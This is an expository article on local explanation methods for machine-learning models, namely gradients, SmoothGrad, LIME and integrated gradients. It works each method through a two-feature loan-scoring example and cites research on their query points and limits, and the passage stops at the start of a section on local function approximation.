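# Local explanations of machine-learning models: what gradients, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals test away from the explained point

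## What a local explanation is, and an example to test it on

In machine learning, a local explanation says why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a bank's software turned down one applicant or why a hospital's software rated one patient as high-risk. Demand for these explanations is greatest where automated decisions affect people's lives. India's central bank requires any lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is a problem for a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on the applicant's data). The bank could name the item of data that some approximation of the model ranks highest, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards.

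Naming a decisive item, or a change that would reverse the decision, makes a claim about how the model treats people who differ from the applicant. Explanation methods vary in which other people the claim covers and in how much a reader can learn about them from the explanation.

### A lender's model

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. The numbers in the list are the features, such as income or age. The list is an input x, a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and f(x) is its score. A lender compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to make a loan, and this decision is the label. (Introductory texts often use "label" to mean the thing to be predicted, such as the future price of wheat in Google's guide to machine-learning terms. In work on explanations, it usually means the model's own decision, right or wrong.)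 The data distribution is the probability distribution from which real inputs come. It determines which combinations of feature values are common, which are rare and which never occur.

The example model is small enough to check by hand. It has two features, income x1 and savings x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is their product, f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, and the lender grants a loan if the score is at least 0.5. Across applicants, income and savings are independent and uniformly distributed. The explained point, the input whose prediction needs an explanation, is an applicant x0 = (0.8, 0.5) with a high income and middling savings. Her score is 0.40, so the lender refuses her.

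Because the features are independent, the average score is the product of their averages, 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The lender approves applicants on or above the curve x1 · x2 = 0.5, which runs from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5) and cuts off the top right corner of the square. That corner has an area of 0.5 − 0.5 · ln 2, or about 0.153, so the lender refuses 84.7% of applicants.

The applicant scores higher than roughly 77% of the others, and neither her income nor her savings is below average. The lender refuses her because its threshold is high. Explaining why she scored 0.40 when the average is 0.25 therefore means listing points in her favour, while explaining the refusal means listing what she lacks. The two features also interact, so an extra 0.1 of income adds 0.05 to the score of a person with savings of 0.5, but 0.09 if the person has savings of 0.9.

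In other respects this model is easier to explain than a real one. Its score changes smoothly, while the score of a large collection of trees changes in jumps. Income and savings are also independent, so no combination of the two is unusual, which would hardly be true of real applicants.

### Kinds of explanation

The lender's formula is short enough to understand without a special method. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, calls such models interpretable by design. Post-hoc explanation is for the remaining cases. A developer trains a model of any complexity, then applies a separate procedure to explain it. Some of these procedures are model-agnostic, meaning they only feed the model inputs and read its outputs. Others are model-specific and use internal parts, such as the weights of a neural network.

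A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across the data distribution. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) connects the two through one measure, the relevance of a feature. For example, the local relevance of the applicant's income is the probability that a random applicant with the same income receives the same label as she does. The global relevance of income is the average of this probability over applicants drawn from the data distribution. The paper defines the measure for features with finitely many values, but the same arithmetic applies to continuous features.

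Among applicants with an income of 0.8, the lender refuses everyone with savings below 0.625, so the local relevance of income is 62.5%. This is lower than the overall refusal rate of 84.7%, as expected if her income counts in her favour. Savings of 0.5 have a local relevance of 100%, because any income below the maximum leaves the score short of the threshold.

Unlike the local figures, the global figures are the same for income and savings. At an income u below 0.5 the lender refuses everybody, so any two applicants with that income receive the same label. At a higher income the lender refuses a share 0.5/u of applicants, so two applicants receive the same label with probability (0.5/u)² + (1 − 0.5/u)². The average over all incomes is 1.5 − ln 2, or 80.7%, and savings have the same global relevance because the formula treats both features alike. A reader could not tell from the global figures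 alone that savings settled this case, and might wrongly conclude from the local figures alone that the lender gives more weight to savings than to income.

Local explanations also differ in form. An attribution gives each feature one number. A rule lists conditions the applicant meets, under which the label mostly stays the same. An example point is another input, typically one with the opposite label, that the reader can compare with the explained one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat attribution as the narrow task of dividing one prediction among the features, and explanation as the wider category.

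An explanation's form affects how easily a reader can tell what question it answers. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that rules and example points answer clear everyday questions, such as "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Attributions are meant to show which features are important, but different methods give very different answers for the same prediction. Bordt and his co-authors infer that the methods cannot all formalise the same idea of importance.

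### Why every method needs other inputs

Suppose the applicant learns only that her score is 0.40. The lender's model might be x1 · x2, x1/2, which doesn't depend on savings, 0.8 · x2, which doesn't depend on income, or a constant 0.40 for everyone. All four give her the same score, so the lender would refuse her under any of them. Under 0.8 · x2 she would get the loan by raising her savings to 0.625, under x1/2 she would need the highest possible income, and under the constant nothing she did would help. To tell these models apart, we need to know what they return for other applicants.

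*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) illustrates the point with a tautological explanation that just returns f(x0), which is perfectly faithful to the model but useless. An explanation that depends only on the applicant's own data, such as the name of her largest feature, is also useless, because it would be the same for every possible model.

A local method therefore has to use the model's outputs at other inputs, called its query points. Model-agnostic methods do this directly, following a routine that *Methods Overview* breaks into four steps: sample some data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results.

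An input is a query point if the explanation depends on the model's output there, whether or not anyone runs the model on it. Methods that work on a model's internals are therefore less of an exception than they seem, although Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) list the direct analysis of model components as a separate approach, alongside altering the inputs and fitting a simpler substitute model. Software can compute a slope from a network's weights without running the model on any altered input, but the slope still describes how the output changes nearby, and it would be different if the nearby outputs were different.

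"Local" describes what a method explains and is a poor guide to where the method tests the model. Usage varies, and *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model that closely approximates the original within a ball of some radius around the input. Some of the best-known methods are hardly local by that definition.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, examined two local explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. Their test model returns twice the square of its second feature when the first feature is positive, and minus the square of the second feature otherwise. They expected the first feature to receive a larger attribution when its value was close to zero, where the output jumps. Both methods gave it an attribution of the same size at any distance from the jump. The researchers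 trace this to the reference points, which both methods sample from the whole population. A straight-line fit in a small neighbourhood also misled. When the first feature was just below zero, the fit credited the second feature with raising the output, although it actually lowers it there.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly objects that Shapley values, which SHAP computes, are less local because they average over all subsets of the features. Changing the comparison population can even reverse the result. In a credit-scoring example from *Do not explain without context* (2021), the score is a positively weighted sum of wages and savings. For the same customer and model, wages had the most positive effect when the comparison group was the whole population, but the most negative effect when it was only the customers who had repaid their loans.

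Bordt and colleagues define an explanation as a statistic of a function, meaning a procedure that takes the entire model, a probability distribution and a point, and returns a few numbers. The definition doesn't require the procedure to use only the model's behavior near that point.

### Query points and three questions

Each of the common methods has its own characteristic set of query points.

| Method | Query points | Form of the explanation |
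|---|---|---|
| Gradient | An arbitrarily small ball around x0 | Attribution |
| SmoothGrad, LIME | A cloud of randomly altered copies of x0 | Attribution |
| Integrated gradients | A path to x0 from a baseline, an input that serves as the reference | Attribution |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Slices of inputs that share some feature values with x0, together with the average score | Attribution |
| Anchor | A box of inputs that contains x0 | Rule |
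| Counterfactual | A single point with a different label | Example point |

The ball around the refused applicant contains only people almost identical to her. The slices are two lines across the whole square, one containing everybody with an income of 0.8 and the other everybody with savings of 0.5.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods, including all those in the table, fit a simple linear model to the original one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that no method is best in every neighbourhood. If the original model is too complicated for any simple model to match, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is always inaccurate in some other.

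Sarpong and Commey reach a compatible conclusion in their survey: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace attributions to five choices that users rarely see. Four of these concern which other inputs to use: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, and the distribution of altered copies.

People who receive an explanation usually want to know about other inputs as well. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) mentions a loan applicant who asks whether earning more would be enough, and a doctor who asks how a change in blood pressure would alter the predicted outcome. An explanation can help them only if it constrains the model at the inputs they have in mind, which may lie far from the query points. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise asking which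 specific questions something can answer, rather than whether it counts as an "explanation".

For a local method, following this advice means asking which inputs the explanation depends on, what a reader can conclude from it about the model's outputs at those inputs, and what it does not establish.

The score of 0.40 alone is a useful baseline. It shows only what the model returns for the applicant's own data, so any model that returns 0.40 for that data is still possible, including one that ignores savings. An explanation improves on the score only if it rules out some of these models, such as one that returns 0.40 for every input and would refuse her whatever she earned or saved.

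## The gradient and what it says about small changes

A direct way to use the model's outputs at other inputs is to change one feature slightly and see how far the score moves. Raise the applicant's income by a small amount h, divide the change in her score by h, and let h shrink towards zero. The limit is the partial derivative of the score with respect to income:

∂f/∂x1 = lim (h → 0) [f(0.8 + h, 0.5) − f(0.8, 0.5)] / h

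The gradient, written ∇f(x0), is the list of these limits, one per feature. With savings fixed at 0.5, each unit of income adds half a unit of score, so the ratio for income is 0.5 whatever the size of h. The ratio for savings is 0.8. The gradient at x0 is therefore (0.5, 0.8), and by this measure savings matter more than income. This ranking depends on the units, so it could change if the lender measured savings on another scale.

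Gradient saliency uses these numbers as an explanation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, so they approximated it near the photograph with a linear model whose weights are the gradient. They took the absolute value of the derivative for each pixel (the largest of the three for a colour image) and displayed the results as a picture, the saliency map. Computing a map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique.

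Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the brightest pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels should lie on the object. To some extent they did. A procedure that used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been trained without object locations.

### Sensitivity and contribution

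A gradient measures sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes. Someone who asks why she got a score of 0.40 may instead want to know each feature's contribution, meaning how much of the score is due to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by sensitivity, though both rankings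 are correct.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same confusion in a test on data with known effects. Three of the features had a linear effect on the outcome, and gradients gave each a relevance close to one whatever its value, even though a large value contributes more to the prediction than a small one.

Gradient times input is a simple attempt to turn sensitivities into contributions by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value. For the investor, this gives exactly the $105,000 and $10,000. For the loan applicant, it gives 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40 for income and 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.40 for savings. The two features are now equal, and their contributions add up to 0.80, twice her actual score.

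The double counting comes from the interaction between the features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Setting either the applicant's income or her savings to zero would lower the model's output by 0.40, as estimated. Setting both to zero can't lower it by 0.80, the sum of the two estimates, because it can fall by only 0.40.

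Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the dependence on units. A feature measured in cents instead of dollars has a value a hundred times larger and a derivative a hundred times smaller, so the product is the same. But the product depends on where zero lies on the feature's scale. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method implicitly compares the input with a reference of all zeros. Zero income is a natural reference for a lender, but zero degrees is an arbitrary one for a medical model that uses body temperature, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change the attribution without changing any prediction.

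The method also does not check what the model returns at zero. Han and colleagues derive it by scaling the whole input by a random factor between a and 1, fitting a linear model to the slopes, and letting a approach 1. The query points therefore converge on the applicant, as they do for the plain gradient, and the claim about zero is extrapolated from them.

### How far a gradient carries

By definition, the gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change almost perfectly, but the definition does not specify how small the change must be. If the applicant raises both her income and her savings by 0.1, the gradient predicts a score of 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.53. The true score is 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54.

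To bound this error for a model in general, we need to know how fast the gradient itself can change. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines a function as β-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them. Suppose the applicant moves in a straight line from x0 to x0 + v, where v lists the changes in her features and ‖v‖ is the length of the move. When she has covered a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from the one at x0 by at most β · t · ‖v‖. Her score is then changing at a rate, per unit of t, that differs from the linear prediction by at most β · t · ‖v‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a factor of one half:

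|f(x0 + v) − f(x0) − ∇f(x0) · v| ≤ (β/2) · ‖v‖²

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) contains a full proof along these lines. The error in the gradient's estimate grows with the square of the distance, so a step ten times as long can produce an error a hundred times as large.

In the lender's model the gradient at (x1, x2) is (x2, x1), so the distance between two applicants' gradients equals the distance between the applicants, and β is 1. For the step of 0.1 in both features, ‖v‖² is 0.02 and the bound is 0.01, which equals the true error. For other steps the error can be smaller than the bound, because it is the product of the two changes and is therefore zero when only one feature changes.

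A reader who knows the score, the gradient and β, but not the formula, can draw firm conclusions about other applicants. Within a distance of 0.1 from x0, the linear part can add at most 0.0943 to the score and the curvature at most 0.005. Every applicant in that range therefore scores below 0.5, and the lender refuses them all. If only savings change, the linear prediction reaches the threshold at savings of 0.625. The true score there could differ from the prediction by up to about 0.008, so the reader can be certain of approval only from savings of about 0.637.

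None of this follows from the gradient alone. It also requires a β that holds along the whole path. For very simple models, a short formula can give β from the weights, but deep networks have no such formula. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives β for a model that passes a weighted sum of the features through a smooth curve. It equals the curve's largest second derivative, in absolute value, times the squared length of the weight vector. For logistic regression, that is about 0.096 times the squared length.

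### Flat regions, jumps and ripples

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. This is correct for small changes, and even setting one input to zero would leave the output at 1. But setting both to zero would lower it to 0, so a reader who takes the zeros for contributions will wrongly conclude that neither input matters. Integrated gradients, a method covered in the next section, address this by averaging gradients along a path.

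The network also has a kink where the ceiling begins. The gradient jumps at a kink, so no finite β covers a step across one. Many neural networks consist largely of units with such kinks, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that returns 0 until its input reaches 10 and the excess over 10 after that. As the input passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, while the output barely changes.

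The gradient is even less informative for a decision tree. The tree gives the same score to everyone in a box of feature values and jumps at the edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With enough splits, a tree could match the lender's formula to within 0.001 for every applicant, and the refused applicant's gradient would still be (0, 0). A bank whose credit model combines several hundred trees would also get zeros for practically all its customers. Günther and colleagues observe that a zero gradient rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's own values, but this doesn't narrow down the scores of other applicants, since a tree without such a split can match an excluded tree's scores for any finite set of them.

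Smooth models offer no protection by themselves. Add a ripple to the lender's formula:

f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 + 0.001 · sin(1000 · (x1 − 0.8))

The ripple changes no score by more than 0.001, and it leaves the applicant's score at exactly 0.40. But its slope at her income is 0.001 · 1000 = 1, so her gradient changes from (0.5, 0.8) to (1.5, 0.8), and income now appears to matter almost twice as much as savings. From this gradient she would expect an extra 0.1 of income to raise her score to 0.55 and get her the loan, but it would actually raise her score to just under 0.45. An applicant with the same savings and an income only 0.003 higher would get a derivative of about −0.5 for income, which would suggest that earning more lowers the score.

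All these gradients are accurate, but only over distances much shorter than the ripple's wavelength of 0.006. The error bound depends on β, which, for a function with continuous second derivatives, must be at least the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (*Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions*, 2025). The ripple raises β from 1 to about 1,000. For the step of 0.1 in both features, the error bound becomes 10, on a scale where true scores run from 0 to about 1. To keep the guaranteed error below 0.01, the applicant could move no further than 0.0045.

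A smaller and faster ripple could produce any gradient. Günther and colleagues formalize this as a theorem, which a later section covers.

### Why image gradients look noisy

Saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers tend to look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. Maps of robust classifiers, which developers train to keep their outputs steady under small changes to the image, look much cleaner and often trace the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an early explanation of the difference.

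Suppose that in the loan example every applicant's income equalled her savings. The formulas x1 · x2 and x1² would then give identical scores to all real applicants, and no amount of applicant data would distinguish them. At the point (0.6, 0.6) their gradients are (0.6, 0.6) and (1.2, 0), which give the same slope along the diagonal, where the applicants are, but different slopes in every other direction. A similar problem arises with photographs. Almost any random change to the pixels produces an off-data input, one that the data distribution never or almost never produces (papers on the subject say "off-manifold"), and fitting a model to photographs does little to determine its slope in those directions.

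Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model can lose sensitivity to off-data changes with little loss of accuracy, whereas losing sensitivity to realistic changes makes it less accurate. In the loan variant, a penalty on the gradient's length favours (0.6, 0.6), whose length is 0.85, over (1.2, 0), whose length is 1.2. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that, for vanishingly small random noise, the share of a model's response due to off-data noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-data component. A model that does not respond to off-data changes therefore has a gradient that points along the data.

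Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fit this account. With little or no robust training, networks responded more to off-data noise than to noise along the data. As robust training increased, the response to off-data noise fell while the response to noise along the data stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble the directions in which a generative model would alter an image to make it more typical of its class. With too much robust training, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the data, accuracy dropped steeply, and the resemblance faded. The theorem does not establish that robust training must have this effect, so Srinivas and colleagues rely on informal arguments and these measurements for that step.

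A grainy gradient map can still be accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that were identical except for how sharply their ReLUs bent. On three image collections, networks with sharper bends produced gradient maps with more fine-grained detail. They attribute the grain to sharp transitions in the network's learned function, which would make it more like the ripple above than like measurement error. Methods that smooth the map afterwards, such as averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network, so they are somewhat less faithful to the original.

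Robust training changes the network itself. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain more exactly why the resulting maps are sparse, with most pixels near zero. Adversarial training, the best-known form of robust training, fits the model to the worst small alteration of each image, usually one that can shift every pixel by at most ε. To first order, such an attack can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. For the loan applicant, an attack that shifts each feature by up to 0.01 could move the score by about 0.01 · (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.013. Training against these attacks therefore penalises this sum, and statisticians have long used the same kind of penalty to push small coefficients to zero.

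Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the penalties shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach (along a subsequence) a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among such classifiers, it minimises this sum, averaged over the data, plus a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain measures of error. Results for deeper networks were consistent with the theorem. Even a small ε, which left accuracy about the same, made gradients sparser on both CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Training against attacks that limit the total squared change instead of the change per pixel did not have this effect, which supports the proposed mechanism.

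Training that makes gradient maps sparser can also make them less stable relative to the network's outputs. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image collections. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a sparsity index for gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, and the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But the maps changed more relative to the small changes in the network's outputs, and an instability score that measures this rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%. Blurring the network's internal signals during training reduced the instability score on all three collections, but on CIFAR-10 only from 2.55 to 2.54.

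Participants in a 65-person study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks. A participant could give a high rating without knowing how far a pixel must change before the gradient stops predicting the network's response.

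## Neighbourhoods and paths: SmoothGrad, LIME and integrated gradients

The ripple in the previous section tripled the applicant's gradient for income without changing any score by more than 0.001. A gradient describes such a small region that it can miss the trend a short distance away. An obvious remedy is to use a region of finite size. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a cloud of points around the input. LIME fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line that ends at the input. The user has to choose the region for each method, and the explanation depends on that choice.

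### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 as a way to remove noise from gradient maps. The method makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to every feature of each copy, computes the gradient at each copy and takes the average:

SmoothGrad(x0) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x0 + ξi), where each ξi comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The user chooses σ, which sets the size of the region, and n, which determines how precisely the average represents it.

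The ripple adds cos(1000 · ξ) to the income slope of a copy whose income differs from the applicant's by ξ. The average of this term over the noise is exp(−(1000σ)²/2), or 0.011 when σ is 0.003. Even this little noise lowers the income figure from 1.5 to 0.511, close to the 0.5 of the formula without the ripple. A figure computed from 50 copies would typically differ from this exact average by about 0.1.

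For the lender's original formula, SmoothGrad gives (0.5, 0.8) for every σ, because the gradient at (x1, x2) is (x2, x1) and the noise averages out. But the linear prediction from these slopes becomes less accurate as σ grows. As before, its error is the product of the changes in income and savings. Over the noisy copies, the root-mean-square error is σ², or 0.01 for a σ of 0.1 and 0.09 for a σ of 0.3. When σ is 0.3, about a quarter of the copies also have an income above 1, the top of the scale, so the average includes slopes at incomes that no applicant can have.

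σ matters more when the model has a flat region. The small network from the previous section, which adds its two inputs and caps the sum at 1, has a gradient of (0, 0) when both inputs equal 1. SmoothGrad gives a positive result there only if the noise brings the sum of the inputs below 1 in some copies. This happens in practically none of the copies when σ is 0.1, but in about 8% when σ is 0.5, which gives a result of (0.08, 0.08).

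The method doesn't work at all on decision trees, because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is any average of its gradients. A method that uses the model's scores instead of its gradients doesn't have this problem.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dates from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It replaces the model with a simpler one, called a surrogate, that approximates it around the explained point. The procedure has four steps:

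1. Draw altered copies x1, ..., xn of the input from a perturbation distribution.
2. Run the model on each copy to get its score f(xi).
3. Give each copy a weight πi that falls with its distance from x0, usually πi = exp(−‖xi − x0‖² / (2ν²)).
4. Choose the linear model g that minimises Σ πi · (f(xi) − g(xi))² + Ω(g).

The weights of g are the explanation. The penalty Ω keeps g simple, for example by setting most of its weights to zero, so the reader sees only a few features. The user has to choose the perturbation distribution, the number of copies, the penalty and the kernel width ν, which determines how fast the weights πi fall with distance.

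Suppose the copies of the refused applicant cover the whole square evenly and there is no penalty. With a very narrow kernel, only copies close to her count, and the fit gives (0.5, 0.8), the same as the gradient. The fit becomes (0.5, 0.5) when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. At any width, the weight on savings equals the average income of the copies, weighted by πi. It falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as the kernel widens, and is 0.68 at a width of 0.3.

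The narrow fit correctly gives 0.625 as the savings the applicant would need to reach the threshold. The fit for the whole square, −0.25 + 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2, gives 0.70. However, the second fit describes applicants in general better, with a root-mean-square error over the square of 0.083, compared with 0.120 for the narrow fit.

This trade-off becomes harder as models get more complicated. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe how linear explanations hold in smaller neighbourhoods as functions become more complex. Neighbourhood fidelity, a standard measure of an explanation's quality, is the average squared difference between surrogate and model over the neighbourhood. Nagarajan and Li use a mirrored version, in which they take the explanations made for nearby points and measure how far their predictions at a given point are from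 the model's output there. In practice, a surrogate's fit can be modest. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied LIME to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the median explanation, the surrogate accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output among the altered copies, and for a fifth of the explanations it accounted for less than half.

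### What binning does to LIME

The standard software for tabular data works differently by default, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes. The software divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training examples. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value inside that bin. Instead of these values, the surrogate receives a 1 for each feature where the copy falls in the same bin as the explained point and a 0 for every other feature. The weight πi depends only on how many bins match. The output is a set of statements such as "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important".

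The applicant's income of 0.8 lies in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1. Her savings of 0.5 lie on the upper edge of the second bin, from 0.25 to 0.5. With many copies, no penalty and a very wide kernel, LIME gives her income bin a coefficient of 0.25 and her savings bin −0.083. The savings coefficient is negative because people in her bin save 0.375 on average, compared with 0.542 in the other three bins. Savings of 0.501 would put her in the third bin, where people save 0.625 on average, compared with 0.458 in the others, and the coefficient would be +0.083. Adding 0.001 to her savings therefore makes them count in her favour instead of against her, although her score barely changes. Narrowing the kernel changes the size of the coefficients but not their signs.

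Garreau and von Luxburg prove the general result behind this example, that the explanation depends on the explained point only through the bins it falls in. The explanation therefore stays the same while the point remains in those bins, and can change completely when the point crosses a boundary.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, works out the effect of the kernel width. It assumes a linear model, normally distributed data, and weights that depend on the actual distance between a copy and the explained point. As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficient for a feature approaches the model's own coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's average inside the explained point's bin and its average outside, with each copy weighted by πi.

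The first factor gives a feature that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, as it should. But the second factor can also be zero, and then LIME misses a feature that matters. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the explained value is 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67, with its midpoint at 0.34. The weighting centres the copies on 0.5/(1 + ν²), which is close to 0.5 for a narrow kernel and close to 0 for a wide one. At a ν of about 0.69, the copies centre on the midpoint of the bin, the averages inside and outside are equal, and the coefficient is zero however heavily the model relies on the feature. At smaller widths, the formula gives the coefficient the wrong sign, because most of the weighted copies outside the bin lie above it and the values inside look low by comparison.

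An extremely narrow kernel fails in another way, because it gives weight only to copies from the explained point's own bins. These copies all give the surrogate the same input, so the best fit is a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that ν is hard to tune.

Narrow kernels also require more computation. *GLIME* (2023) contains a bound on the number of copies that is enough for LIME's coefficients to settle, for the version of the method that switches features on and off. The bound includes the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, so halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. In practice far fewer copies may be enough, since the bound is only a guarantee, but users do see LIME's results change when they run it again. Patel ran it repeatedly with 5,000 copies on the same 120 people, with binning switched off. The median rank correlation between two runs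 for the same person was 0.944, where 1 means the same order of features. For KernelSHAP, a method from the next section, it was 0.997. (KernelSHAP had the larger budget, with 1,500 subsets of features, each combined with 40 reference people.)

Later results for LIME are partly more favourable. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that the coefficients are linear in the model, so the coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients. Adding a ripple of 0.001 to a model can therefore hardly affect the explanation. Under the default settings, the coefficients for a linear model are proportional to its weights, but for decision trees the paper reports artefacts that may mislead a reader. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a similar closed formula for text, where the method deletes words, and again finds that the explanation is linear in the model.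 For images, where LIME switches off whole patches of pixels, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that the coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The user chooses a baseline x′, a reference input such as an applicant with no income and no savings. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the explained point, averages each partial derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

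IGi(x0) = (x0,i − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α · (x0 − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a number of points on the line, and the user chooses how many.

The line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (0.8α, 0.5α). The slope for income is 0.5α, which averages 0.25 along the line. Multiplying this by the change in income of 0.8 gives 0.20. The slope for savings is 0.8α, which averages 0.4, and multiplying by 0.5 also gives 0.20. The attribution is (0.20, 0.20), which sums to the applicant's score of 0.40. Gradient times input gave 0.40 for each feature because it counted the interaction twice.

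For a smooth model, the attributions always sum to f(x0) − f(x′), a property that Sarpong and Commey list as completeness. Each small step along the line changes every feature slightly, and the score changes by the sum of each slope times the change in its feature. Adding these contributions over all steps gives the total change in the score. Completeness fails for decision trees because their slopes are zero wherever they exist, so every attribution is zero even when the score differs between the two ends of the line.

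Integrated gradients solve the plain gradient's problem with the capped network. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until both inputs reach 0.5, then stays flat. The slope for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input receives 0.5, and together they account for the output of 1.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely:

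| Baseline | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no income or savings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 0.5), average income and savings | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1), highest income and savings | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

Compared with someone who has nothing, the applicant owes her score equally to income and savings. Compared with an average applicant, only her income sets her apart, since her savings are average. Compared with the best possible applicant, she falls short mainly because of her savings. A refused applicant would probably find the last comparison the most useful, but a common default is a baseline of all zeros. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives such as the population mean, random draws from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy.

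The straight line is also a choice. If the path from (0, 0) raises income first, the score stays at zero until savings begin to rise, so savings receive the whole 0.40. Raising savings first gives the whole amount to income instead. Researchers have also proposed paths that adapt to the model or pass through progressively less blurred images.

An attribution of 0.20 does not tell the applicant what any single change would do. If her income fell to zero while her savings stayed the same, her score would fall by 0.40, twice the figure for income. (A later section covers theorems on what attributions of this kind cannot reveal.)

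### Eight methods as local approximation

As the first section mentioned, Han and colleagues proved that eight attribution methods all fit a simple linear model to the original one. They call their framework local function approximation. In it, an explanation is the simple model g that best matches f on altered copies of the input:

g* = the g in 𝒢 that minimises the expected value of ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ), with ξ drawn from 𝒵

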